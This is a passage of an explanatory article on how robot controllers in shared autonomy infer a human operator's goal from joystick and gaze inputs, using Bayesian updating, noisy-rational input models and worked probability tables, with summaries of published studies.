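# Inferring a human operator's goal from control inputs in real time

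## The problem and its basic terms

Goal inference from control inputs means working out what a person is trying to do from how they steer a machine. For example, a person with very limited movement might use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one particular bite of food on a plate. The arm's software receives the joystick signals but no direct information about which bite the person wants. If it can narrow the choice down early, it can take over part of the steering. The person is the operator and the software is the controller. Engineers call this arrangement shared autonomy because the operator and the controller steer the machine together.

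The help matters because a joystick can control only some of a robot arm's movements at once. In a feeding experiment of this kind, reported in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), the input device had two axes, so operators had to switch between three control modes to move the arm. Participants found the help most useful early on, when the arm turned the fork and brought it near the food, because that part of the task took the longest. But at that stage the operator has given only a few inputs, which are rarely enough to identify the goal.

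### The control loop

In a simple example, an operator steers a robot arm over a table with a joystick that moves in eight directions, 45 degrees apart. From the arm's hand, a cup is at 0°, a bottle at 45° and a plate at 90°, all far enough away that these directions barely change over a few inputs. The goal is the outcome the operator wants, which here is to grasp one of the three objects. The candidate goals are those to which the controller assigns a probability, here grasping the cup, the bottle or the plate. The controller's belief is the set of these probabilities at a given moment.

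The operator looks at the table and pushes the joystick. The controller uses the push to update its belief. It may then add a movement of its own or leave the arm to the operator. The arm moves, which changes the state (the positions of the arm and the objects), and the operator looks again and gives the next input. In Javdani and colleagues' system, this cycle ran fifty times a second, so a one-second push counted as fifty inputs.

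The controller never observes the operator's goal, only actions that depend on it. Similarly, the operator can infer the controller's belief about the goal only from how the arm moves. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) treats this limited feedback as a defect and proposes assistance whose motion makes the belief easier to infer.

Once the controller assists, the arm's path depends partly on the controller, so it can be misleading evidence of the operator's goal. Suppose the controller slightly favours the bottle as the likely goal and nudges the hand towards it. If it then inferred the goal from the path, it would count its own nudge as evidence for the bottle and favour it more. Javdani and colleagues describe this feedback and avoid it by using only the operator's inputs as evidence, not the resulting motion.

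### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Before the operator's first push, the controller needs a probability for each candidate goal, called the prior. The prior can be equal across goals, with one third each for the cup, bottle and plate, or it can be higher for the cup because this operator usually drinks first.

The operator then pushes the joystick, say at 45°. The controller needs to know how probable that push would be if the operator wanted the cup, if they wanted the bottle, and if they wanted the plate. These probabilities are called likelihoods, and the rule that gives them is the input model. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) uses a simple input model in which the operator pushes straight at the goal and the joystick adds random error.

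It is easy to mistake the likelihood for the answer. A push at 45° points directly at the bottle, so the bottle makes that push more probable than the cup does. It does not follow that the operator probably wants the bottle. People on their way to the cup also push at 45° now and then, and if this operator almost always wants the cup, the cup may still be the better guess after one such push. The probability of each goal once the controller has taken the push into account is the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it:

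$$
b_t(g) = \frac{P(u_t \mid x_t, g)\; b_{t-1}(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u_t \mid x_t, g')\; b_{t-1}(g')}
$$

Here $b_{t-1}(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ before input number $t$, and $b_0(g)$ is the prior. The operator gives input $u_t$ in state $x_t$, and $P(u_t \mid x_t, g)$ is the likelihood of that input if the goal is $g$. In the denominator, $g'$ runs over all the candidate goals. The update multiplies each goal's previous probability by the likelihood, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to one. The posterior $b_t(g)$ becomes the prior for the next input.

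An input changes the belief only if it is more probable under some of the three goals than under others. If the bottle stood directly behind the cup, no push from a distance would distinguish them, however good the input model. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* applies this to the layout of the table, where the objects can be placed so that the operator's inputs distinguish them quickly.

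The same rule can combine different kinds of evidence. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) had 20 people use a game controller to steer a robot arm and take items out of a container. Their software gave six goals equal starting probabilities, then multiplied each by two likelihoods, one for the joystick's direction and one for where the person was looking on the screen. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that gaze and joystick direction are independent given the goal. This assumption is convenient but probably not quite true for people who look where they steer.

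### Why the controller does not simply ask

The case for inferring a goal rests on settings where the operator can't easily select it, as they could with three buttons for a cup, a bottle and a plate. Javdani and colleagues point out that many goals lie on a continuum, such as where to set down an object or how large a bite to take, and an operator cannot state those precisely. Citing earlier studies, they add that explicit communication makes for poor collaboration and that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers. Naming goals also interrupts the task, because the operator has to stop before moving towards each object and again after every change of mind.

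There is some middle ground between asking operators for their goal and silently watching them. In *Intention Recognition With ProbLog*, Smith, Belle and Petrick (2022) distinguish three cases. In keyhole recognition, the person is unaware of the observer. In adversarial recognition, the person may try to mislead the observer, and in intended recognition, the person deliberately acts in a way that is easy to interpret. An operator at a joystick usually knows that the controller is there and could exaggerate a push to help it infer the goal. Javdani and colleagues nevertheless assume that operators act as if no help were coming, which is close to the keyhole case and keeps the input model simple.

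### The movement and the task it serves

An operator who reaches for the cup wants to grasp it for some reason, such as to drink, to put it in the sink, or to hand it to a guest. The grasp is the goal in the sense used so far, the outcome the operator is pursuing now. The reason for the grasp is the task. Even with a perfect belief about the grasp, a controller would have no information about where to carry the cup next.

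Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, built a system that predicts the two separately, as an "ongoing action" and an "ongoing mission". It uses camera images and a list of completed actions, not joystick inputs, and describes both levels in ordinary language. On test recordings, its descriptions had average similarity scores of 0.825 for the action and 0.821 for the mission, where 1 means that two texts match in meaning. The best scores among models without this training were 0.581 and 0.564.

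A language model, not the operators, drafted the reference descriptions behind those figures from each recording's instruction and opening images, and people checked about half of the recordings. The score for missions therefore measures agreement with a commonsense reading of the scene, which may or may not be what the operator had in mind. A variant that received only the images taken at the moment the movement began still scored 0.793 and 0.792. On this measure at least, watching the movement added rather little, and most of the information lay in the scene and in what had already happened, which in Bayesian terms is information for the prior. This makes sense for tasks, because a push towards the cup looks the same whether the operator means to drink or to wash up, and a sink full of dishes is the better clue.

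In the trials on a real arm, the operator read the predicted mission and approved it before the arm carried on alone. The operator still has to be asked about the goal, but the question is easier to answer because it is a proposal to accept or reject. Jia and colleagues report that the system has no calibrated confidence, meaning stated probabilities that match how often its predictions are right. Without those, a controller cannot identify which predictions are safe to act on, so the system needs the operator's check.

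### How the field came about

Work on the problem began in the late 1970s as plan recognition. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented BELIEVER, a theory of how people make sense of someone else's actions by inferring the goal and fitting the actions into a plan. Most of the programs that followed searched a plan library, a catalogue of every plan the observed person might carry out, for entries that matched the actions. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (Treger and Kaminka, 2022) explains why the library became a burden. One reason is that continuous motion allows far too many paths to list. Kautz (1991) described plan recognition as the inverse of making plans. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) used a Bayesian network, a graph of probabilistic dependencies, to find the most probable plans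 among those that could explain the actions. Around the same time, *Hidden Markov Model analysis of force/torque information in telemanipulation* brought probability to teleoperation, the control of robots from a distance. A hidden Markov model assumes a chain of states that are not directly observed, each of which makes some signals more probable than others. In this case the states were subgoals of the job and the signals were forces on the robot, and the model divided recordings into phases, one for each subgoal. Between 2003 and 2008, several groups used such models to predict what an operator was doing while the operator was still working.

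Cognitive science supplied a way to infer goals without a catalogue of plans. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people who watch an action use a model of how a sensible person would plan, and invert it with Bayes' rule to infer the goal. The likelihood of an action under each goal depends on how well it serves that goal, so nobody has to write the plans down beforehand. (A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes that represents what someone wants.) In one of their experiments, 16 people watched a dot move through mazes with three marked goals and judged where it was heading, and the best model tracked their judgements closely. Treger and Kaminka later simulated an experiment in which 30 people had watched a robot arm approach one of two objects. Those people had recognised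 the goal fastest when the arm's path stayed farthest from the other object, even if the path was inefficient, and none of the algorithms that assume efficient movement reproduced this. This is a problem for a theory of human observers, but a controller only needs to predict operators. Machines shared control with people before any of this work, and Javdani and colleagues cite an example from 1963. Their own system combines shared control with goal inference by using a model of goal-directed inputs to form a belief about the operator's goal, then using that belief to determine how to help.

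### What makes the inference hard

Bayes' rule is simple to calculate, but choosing the assumptions it relies on is difficult. Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back the way she came. She may just be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand the observer didn't know about. The same ambiguity arises when the operator pushes the joystick four times towards the cup at 0° and then once towards 90°.

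Inputs are noisy. The operator's hand may slip, for example, so an input model has to give wrong pushes some probability. That probability determines how far a single push can move the belief about the operator's goal.

The operator may instead have given up on the cup and now want the plate. The four earlier pushes are then evidence about a goal the operator no longer has, and a controller that keeps giving them full weight will be slow to switch to the plate. Javdani and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming a fixed goal.

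Another possibility is that the operator wants an unlisted goal, meaning one that is not among the candidates, such as a napkin that lies beyond the plate. The formula's denominator adds up only the candidate goals, so their probabilities sum to one whatever the operator wants, and every push towards the napkin counts in favour of the plate. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that lists a designer writes in advance will keep missing goals outside the laboratory, because the likely goals change during the work. For example, someone who has just opened the oven may next want to put food in it. In the paper's system, a language model proposes new candidate goals during the task, and the system returns full control to the operator when the inputs fit none of them.

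One push cannot settle which of these explanations is right. If the sixth push returns to 0°, a slip becomes the most likely explanation. If it goes to 90° again, a slip looks doubtful, but the plate and the napkin remain hard to tell apart until the hand has gone past the plate. The simplest model in *Action understanding as inverse planning* assumes one fixed goal and no subgoals, so it can explain a detour only as noise, and anyone who takes one appears erratic. A controller with the same assumptions will classify a change of plan as a slip.

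## Modelling how a noisy operator's inputs depend on the goal

An input model has to allow for operator mistakes. If it gave a push away from the goal zero probability, one twitch of the hand would permanently rule out the right goal, because the probabilities of successive pushes are multiplied together and a product containing a zero stays zero. The usual solution is to allow pushes in any direction but make those that serve the goal better more probable.

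Roboticists call this the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same shape for the energies of gas molecules:

$$
P(u \mid x, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, V_g(x,u)\big)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(\beta\, V_g(x,u')\big)}
$$

Here $V_g(x,u)$ is the value of input $u$ in state $x$ for goal $g$, which is higher when the input serves the goal better. The sum runs over all the inputs $u'$ the operator could have given. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly the operator favours inputs with higher value.

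Baker and colleagues used this rule in their maze experiments. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) applied it to people who shared a set of tasks with a virtual robot. The robot inferred which task the person had chosen from the motion of their avatar, and planned its own work around that guess. It sometimes guessed wrong, but the pairs still finished sooner than with a robot that waited until the person had reached the task. Ten years later, *Legible Shared Autonomy* describes the rule as widely used, and defines the value of an input as the progress it makes towards the goal minus the effort it requires.

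### What β does

When β is 0, an input's value doesn't affect its probability, so each of the joystick's eight directions has a probability of 0.125. As β grows without limit, the operator almost always gives the best input. Real operators fall between these extremes.

Take β = 2, and let the value be the cosine of the angle between the push and the direction of the goal. The cosine is 1 for a push on target, 0 for a push at right angles to it and −1 for a push the opposite way. Exponentiating twice the cosine gives 7.39 on target, 4.11 at 45° off, 1 at 90°, 0.24 at 135° and 0.14 at 180°. Over all eight directions these numbers add up to 18.24, and dividing by that total gives the probabilities:

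| Push | If the goal is the cup (0°) | If the goal is the bottle (45°) | If the goal is the plate (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.405 | 0.226 | 0.055 |
| 45° | 0.226 | 0.405 | 0.226 |
| 90° | 0.055 | 0.226 | 0.405 |
| 135° | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.226 |
| 180° | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| 225° | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 270° | 0.055 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 315° | 0.226 | 0.055 | 0.013 |

Each column adds up to one, but the controller gets its evidence by comparing the numbers within a row. A push at 0° is 7.4 times as probable if the operator wants the cup as if they want the plate. A push at 45° is only 1.8 times as probable for the bottle as for the cup. With β = 5, the 7.4 would become 148, so the controller would treat a single slip towards the plate as 148-to-1 evidence for the plate over the cup, which is a lot to conclude from one push.

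β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the values, because multiplying every value by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) uses β = 10, chosen with the help of 1,968 recorded cursor movements, while *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* uses β = 5. The two papers measure cost differently, so these settings don't show whose operators were more careful.

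### Three ways to score an input

The designer still has to decide what makes an input good for a given goal. One choice is cosine agreement, which compares the operator's input with the action the controller would take if it were pursuing that goal. Fu and colleagues give this as an example of a suitable likelihood. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) takes the actions for comparison from policies (rules that choose an action in each state) trained on demonstrations by several operators. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning* instead measures the angle between the input and the straight line to the goal, and compares the strength of the input with an ideal that shrinks as the cursor gets closer.

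Another choice is excess path cost, which is how much longer the operator's inputs have made the trip to a goal. It equals the distance travelled so far plus the shortest remaining distance, minus the shortest distance from the start. Without the subtraction, the nearest object would have the lowest cost before the operator had touched the joystick. The distance travelled is the same for every goal, so the controller's comparison depends only on how much closer the hand has come to each object.

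Javdani and colleagues use maximum-entropy inverse optimal control, a version of path cost that scores each input separately. As *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, by Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni, describes it, the software first solves the planning problem for each goal. This yields $Q_g(x,u)$, the value of giving input $u$ now and acting sensibly afterwards. The probability of the input is then proportional to $\exp(Q_g(x,u) - V_g(x))$, where $V_g(x)$ is the value of the current state. In the data set that Aronson and colleagues used, the value of giving no input replaces $V_g(x)$. An idle joystick then leaves the belief unchanged wherever the arm is, which seems sensible, since operators often pause to look or think.

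The remaining choice is Gaussian noise, which treats each input as an ideal movement plus an error drawn from a bell curve. In *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, the ideal movement is a push straight at the goal. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) instead assumes that people first form a desired movement and then enter it through an imprecise device, so the errors centre on that movement. *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) keeps this assumption for an arm that moves and turns in three dimensions.

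For the joystick and table in the example, all three give the same probabilities. A short step of length $d$ at an angle $\theta$ to a distant goal shortens the remaining trip by $d\cos\theta$, so the excess is $d(1-\cos\theta)$. For Gaussian noise, the squared distance between a push of length one and the ideal push is $2 - 2\cos\theta$. In both cases, only the $\cos\theta$ term depends on the push, so the formulas differ only in the constant in front of it. With β = 2, the matching Gaussian has a variance of 0.5 in each direction.

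The differences appear when pushes vary in strength, as they do on most joysticks. Cosine agreement uses only direction, so the tremor of a resting hand counts as much as a firm push. Under the Gaussian model, a half-strength push towards the cup favours it over the plate by 2.7 to 1, compared with 7.4 to 1 for a full push. That is reasonable if a weak push means hesitation. But an operator may push gently because the robot's hand is almost at the cup, and then a model with a fixed ideal strength gives the push too little weight.

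### A detour round an obstacle

Suppose a tall jug stands between the hand and the cup. The operator wants the cup and starts with two pushes at 90° to steer round the jug. If the controller compares each push with the straight line to each object, each push favours the plate over the cup by 7.4 to 1, and the two together by about 55 to 1, even though the operator has made no mistake. The path cost in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* would have the same problem, because it measures the remaining distance in a straight line.

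Comparing the input with a planned action helps if the planner takes the jug into account, but a planner usually returns only one route. If that route goes round the jug at 45° and the operator pushes at 315° to pass it on the other side, the push is 90° off the plan and gets a probability of only 0.055. Path cost handles this case better if it measures distance along routes that avoid the jug. Two routes of similar length then have similar values, so a push along either gets a similar probability.

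Even so, path cost depends on the controller's map and on what it counts as a cost. An operator may steer round a puddle that the camera missed, or take the long way to avoid carrying a full cup over a laptop. *Robot Trajectron V2* instead learns the desired movement from successful trajectories, which reached a goal without a collision. The ideal movement can then bend round obstacles before the model adds Gaussian noise. How well this works for the jug presumably depends on whether the training included anything like it.

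The interface can also prevent the operator from moving the robot directly toward the goal. In *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, Aronson and Admoni describe an operator who needs to move a robot diagonally but can push along only one axis at a time. Pushing to the right may be the best available input, even though it fits two goals equally well. If the sum in the Boltzmann formula includes the diagonal push that the operator could not have made, the push to the right looks like a mistake. Removing the diagonal push from the sum corrects this, but the push to the right still does not distinguish between the goals at any value of β.

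### Slips on the interface

In the Boltzmann model, the worse a mistake is, the less often the operator makes it. Aronson and Admoni use this to show that operators who follow the model are easy to help. If there are eight inputs, β = 1, and the best input is worth at least 5 units more than any other, the operator picks a different one at most 4.5% of the time. With a gap of at least 10 units, that limit falls to about 0.03%. The operator therefore almost always gives the right input when a wrong movement would do the most harm.

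A tremor, however, does not subside because the cup is near the edge of the table. For such errors the input model needs a separate step between the push the operator means to give and the push the device measures. If $v$ stands for the intended push,

$$
P(u \mid x, g) = \sum_{v} P(u \mid v)\; P(v \mid x, g)
$$

The factor $P(v \mid x, g)$ can still be the Boltzmann model. The new factor, $P(u \mid v)$, is a table of how often each intended push $v$ produces each measured push $u$.

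Suppose a tremor turns 30% of an operator's pushes 45° anticlockwise, so that an intended 0° registers as 45°. A measured push at 45° then has a probability of 0.280 if the goal is the cup (0.7 × 0.226 + 0.3 × 0.405) and 0.351 if it is the bottle. This push favours the bottle by only 1.26 to 1, down from 1.8 to 1 without the tremor. A push at 315° still favours the cup by 4.1 to 1, as it did without the tremor. Lowering β could not reproduce this pattern, because it would weaken the evidence from both pushes.

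*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) models a noisy operator using a sip-and-puff device, a straw through which people with severe motor impairments can control a machine. Hard and soft sips and puffs gave four commands, two for moving and two for switching between control modes. A user can forget which breath gives which command, or produce a hard puff when they meant a soft one. The researchers measured these errors separately for each of ten participants. They tested the first by showing a command and asking for the right breath, and the second by naming a breath and asking the participant to produce it.

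The participants then steered a simulated robot along set paths, 360 trials in all. When the software estimated that a command was probably unintended, it either blocked the command or replaced it with the one it had inferred. Replacement gave the shortest times and significantly more successful trials. Blocking was slower than no help, because participants had to work out which command would be accepted. The paths were fixed in advance, so the software already had good information about the right command at each point. The experiment therefore supports the slip model as a way to correct commands, but it did not test whether the model helps to identify an unknown goal.

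### Operators with a wrong picture of the machine

An operator's mistaken belief about the machine biases every push in the same way, so its effect doesn't average out over many pushes as random slips tend to. For example, an operator who sits at an angle to the arm might misjudge its directions by 45°. They want the cup and carefully push at what they take to be 0°, but the controller receives 45° every time. The more consistently they push, the higher the probability the controller assigns to the wrong goal, the bottle. Each push favours the bottle by 1.8 to 1, so after ten pushes the odds are about 350 to 1.

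Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model such people as nearly rational in a world that works the way they think it does. The probability of an input is still proportional to an exponentiated value, but the value depends on the operator's own idea of what the input will do:

$$
Q(x,u) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim T(\cdot \mid x,u)}\big[\,R(x,u,x') + \gamma V(x')\,\big]
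$$

Here $T$ is the operator's idea of the dynamics, which gives the states $x'$ they expect to follow from input $u$. $R$ is the reward for that step, $V$ is the value of the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. To find $T$, the method uses people's inputs on tasks with known goals and searches for the dynamics that make those inputs most probable. It needs several such tasks because, with only one, a $T$ in which every input leads straight to the target would explain anything the person did.

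In a simulation, a user steered a dot as though the keys set its speed, when they actually set its acceleration, and so kept swinging past the target. The method recovered the correct parameters for this false belief. Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. Unaided players often crashed, and their inputs would have made more sense in a slower game. The software used this to infer where a player expected the craft to go next, then chose the thruster that would take it there under the real physics.

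With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Some of the benefit may have come from slower flight, because the help also cut the craft's average speed by 30% and the study had no condition that slowed the craft without modelling the player's beliefs. The software inferred only the next state the player wanted, which is easier than choosing among distant goals.

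Gopinath and colleagues object that approaches of this kind attribute every poor command to a false belief, when some are physical slips. The distinction matters for a controller because a slip has little effect on the next command, while a false belief affects every command. Reddy and colleagues also assume that the belief stays fixed. That is plausible for someone who has had some practice but still finds the machine awkward. It is less plausible for a beginner, who may learn how the machine moves within minutes.

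### What gaze adds

Even with a good model of the joystick, an operator's inputs may contain little information about the goal for much of a task. With the angle-based model in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning*, the controller identified the goal of a cursor movement in 74.6% of test cases after a quarter of the path, and in 98.7% after three quarters. Inferring the goal is harder with a robot arm. Aronson and colleagues studied 64 recorded trials in which people used a joystick to spear one of three marshmallows. Inference from the joystick identified the right marshmallow in only 53% of trials, even with all the data from the trial. Participants spent roughly the first half of the trial turning the arm into position, which required much the same inputs whichever marshmallow they wanted.

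People often look at an object well before they steer towards it, so gaze can provide early evidence of their goal. Aronson and colleagues labelled each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one thing, with the object the person was looking at. They then trained a hidden Markov model for each goal on the order and length of these fixations, and used it to calculate the likelihood of a sequence of fixations given that goal. Only 16% of fixations were on a marshmallow that could be a goal, and people spent much of the time watching the robot.

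Inference from gaze identified the correct goal in 67% of trials. For people whose recordings were not used in training, it was correct in 59%, only four trials more than inference from the joystick. Gaze seems to improve speed more than accuracy. When the prediction started wrong and ended right, it typically settled after 8.6% of the trial with gaze and 45% with the joystick, although the joystick figure comes from only nine trials.

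Aronson and Admoni then tested gaze in a live system. Twelve people steered a real arm from home to grasp one of two cups, while the controller inferred the goal from the joystick, from gaze or from both. Gaze gave an early prediction in 21 of the 47 trials that used both signals, and these 21 were shorter and took less joystick input than trials with the joystick alone. But the researchers grouped the trials afterwards, and people who looked promptly at their cup may also have steered faster. Across all the trials, adding gaze produced no measurable improvement.

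Trials took longer when the controller inferred the goal from gaze alone. A stray glance at the wrong cup could send the arm towards it. The operator would then watch that cup to avoid hitting it, which the controller treated as further evidence that they wanted it. One participant compared the experience to "trying to hold onto a slimy eel". Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze for the first guess and ignoring it once the joystick inputs begin to distinguish the goals, whereas the combined condition multiplied the two kinds of evidence throughout.

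## Updating the belief with each input

With an input model in hand, the controller updates its belief by multiplication. Take an operator whose goal stays fixed, and assume that each push depends only on the goal and the current state, so that earlier pushes make no difference. The probability of a series of pushes is then the product of their separate probabilities, and the belief after $t$ inputs is

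$$
b_t(g) \propto b_0(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(u_i \mid x_i, g)
$$

The sign ∝ means the controller still has to rescale the results to add up to one. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* writes its update with this sign. The previous belief contains every factor except the newest, so the controller can discard each push after using it. It needs to store only three numbers, for the cup, the bottle and the plate, however long the operator has been steering. Genua and colleagues use this recursive form and state the independence assumption behind it.

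### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the three goals start with equal probabilities and the operator pushes at 0° four times. With β = 2, each of these pushes has a likelihood of 0.405 for the cup, 0.226 for the bottle and 0.055 for the plate. Multiplying and rescaling after each push gives:

| Pushes at 0° | Cup | Bottle | Plate | Log-odds, cup over bottle | Log-odds, cup over plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
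| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 1.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.0003 | 2.34 | 8 |

The plate drops out almost at once. The bottle takes longer, because the model expects people on their way to the bottle to push at 0° fairly often. The cup's probability also rises by less each time, although all four pushes carry the same evidence. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two goals' probabilities, show this more clearly. For any two goals $g$ and $h$,

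$$
\ln\frac{b_t(g)}{b_t(h)} = \ln\frac{b_{t-1}(g)}{b_{t-1}(h)} + \ln\frac{P(u_t \mid x_t, g)}{P(u_t \mid x_t, h)}
$$

The denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for both goals and cancels, so each push adds a number to the log-odds. A push at 0° adds 0.59 to the cup's log-odds over the bottle and 2 to its log-odds over the plate. Log-odds of zero mean that two goals are equally probable, 2.2 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and 2.94 to odds of 19 to 1.

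Storing the belief as log-odds also prevents a programming error. If the joystick reports fifty samples a second and the operator holds it at 0°, the plate's probability shrinks by a factor of 7.4 with every sample. After about seven and a half seconds, it is smaller than the smallest number that standard floating-point arithmetic can represent, so the computer rounds it to zero, and no later push can raise it again.

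The order of the pushes doesn't affect the belief as long as the objects are far away, because addition gives the same result in any order. This follows from assuming a fixed goal, and it can produce odd results. If the operator pushes four times at 0° and once at 90°, the belief is 0.72 for the cup, 0.28 for the bottle and 0.002 for the plate. One more push at 90° makes the bottle the most likely goal, at 0.61, although the operator has never pushed towards it. If the goal is fixed, an object in the middle best explains pushes on either side of it.

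### How fast the belief moves

Real operators don't push at 0° every time. If they want the cup and behave as the model describes, 23% of their pushes go to 45°, and each of these takes 0.59 off the cup's log-odds over the bottle. Another 23% go to 315°, on the far side of the cup from the bottle, and each of these adds 1.41. To get the average gain per push, weight the gain from each direction by how often the operator pushes that way:

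$$
D = \sum_{u} P(u \mid x, \text{cup}) \,\ln\frac{P(u \mid x, \text{cup})}{P(u \mid x, \text{bottle})}
$$

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two goals produce identical inputs and positive otherwise. It is 0.41 for the cup against the bottle and 1.40 for the cup against the plate. To reach odds of 19 to 1 from equal priors, the log-odds have to grow by 2.94, which takes about seven inputs against the bottle and two against the plate.

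For this input model, the divergence is 1.40 × (1 − cos Δ), where Δ is the angle between the two goals as seen from the robot's hand. For small angles, halving the angle roughly quadruples the number of inputs needed. Two objects 20° apart would need about 35 inputs, and two objects 10° apart about 140. If the operator were steadier, with a precision of β = 5, and the controller used that value, the average gain against the bottle would be 1.3 and two or three inputs would be enough.

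A strong prior for the wrong goal increases the time needed to infer the right one. If the controller starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the bottle over the cup, an operator who wants the cup needs about five more inputs to make the two equally likely.

These are averages, and individual runs vary a lot. After seven inputs from an operator who wants the cup, the bottle still has the higher probability in about 11% of runs. A controller that is about to do something hard to undo may therefore need a worst-case estimate. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) treated the belief as the state of a dynamical system and the person's actions as its inputs. This let them use control theory to calculate the shortest and longest times the belief could take to reach 90% for the true goal.

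In one of their simulations, a self-driving car had to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, which might go straight or turn. The self-driving car guarded against both possibilities until a set time, then committed to one. When the researchers set that time by rule of thumb, at about a third of a second, the cars collided on average if the starting belief was evenly split or wrong. When the car waited for the calculated worst-case time, the smallest gap between the cars averaged at least 0.54 metres with every starting belief they tried. It also got closer to its destination than a car that guarded against both possibilities throughout.

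The worst case depends on how improbable an action the designer allows. Bajcsy and colleagues excluded any action with a probability below 0.27 given the true goal. With a cutoff of 0.3 on the joystick, an operator who wants the cup could push only at 0°, and the belief would reach 90% after four inputs. A cutoff of 0.2 would also allow pushes at 45°, so the operator could keep pushing toward the bottle indefinitely and the belief in the cup would never reach 90%.

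The best case is more useful to an operator who wants to be understood. With the cutoff at 0.2, the quickest way to indicate the cup is to push at 315°. Two such pushes bring the probability of the cup to 94%, while two pushes straight at it bring it only to 75%. Bajcsy and colleagues found the same pattern for a simulated pedestrian, who revealed a destination soonest by veering to one side early. The detour makes the trip longer, so it is worthwhile only if the help that follows saves more time than the detour adds.

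### When the belief settles on the right goal

If the operator behaves as modelled, the average gain in log-odds per input settles near the divergence as inputs accumulate. The divergence is above zero for a rival goal if the operator's inputs distinguish it from the true goal. If this holds for every rival, and the true goal is among the candidates with a prior above zero, the log-odds grow without limit and the probability of the true goal approaches one.

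The last requirement is less strict than it sounds, because different inputs can rule out different rivals. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees*, proved a convergence theorem for a controller that learns a machine's unknown parameters while running it. They call a set of parameter values a blind zone if data from a particular situation cannot distinguish them. The belief converges on the true value if the prior gives that value some probability and the situations the machine keeps returning to together leave no blind zone.

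The theorem is about machines, but the same argument applies to operators. Suppose the cup is behind the bottle from one position, and the bottle and the plate line up from another. Neither position is enough to identify the goal, but a few pushes from each are. However, the theorem assumes unlimited data, and a reach for a cup takes only seconds. If the hand doesn't get to the second position before the operator must choose, the guarantee doesn't help in practice.

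Whole stretches of a task can be blind in this sense, like the first half of Aronson and colleagues' marshmallow trials, when operators were turning the arm into position. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) designed a robot that looks for states where the person's next action would help reveal their goal. For each state, it adds up how much the predicted next actions differ between every pair of goals. If the predicted action is the same for every goal, the total is zero. If the total exceeds a threshold, the researchers call the state a critical decision point, and the robot plans its own moves to bring the person there.

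Ghose and colleagues tested this on cooking, where a person and a robot took turns to prepare one of 30 dishes. Salad and stew share many ingredients, so watching the person fetch them reveals little about which dish is being made. The robot therefore helped gather the ingredients, then left the person to put the kale into either a bowl or a pan, which would show the difference. The researchers report that their method inferred the dish earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with. Even so, a neural network trained to name the dish from a sequence of actions was right on only 84% of the sequences held back from training, which Ghose and colleagues attribute to the steps that dishes share.

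If the input model is wrong, the belief may still settle on the right goal, but more slowly. Suppose the controller's model leaves out the tremor that turns 30% of pushes 45° anticlockwise. An operator who wants the cup then produces the cup's usual inputs 70% of the time and the bottle's usual inputs 30% of the time. The average gain for the cup over the bottle falls from 0.41 to 0.16, and reaching odds of 19 to 1 takes about 18 inputs instead of seven. If the tremor affected more than half the pushes, the average gain would be negative and the belief would converge on the bottle. In general, the belief settles on the candidate whose input model diverges least from the operator's actual behaviour, and that candidate's probability approaches one even if the match is poor.

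### Arranging the objects

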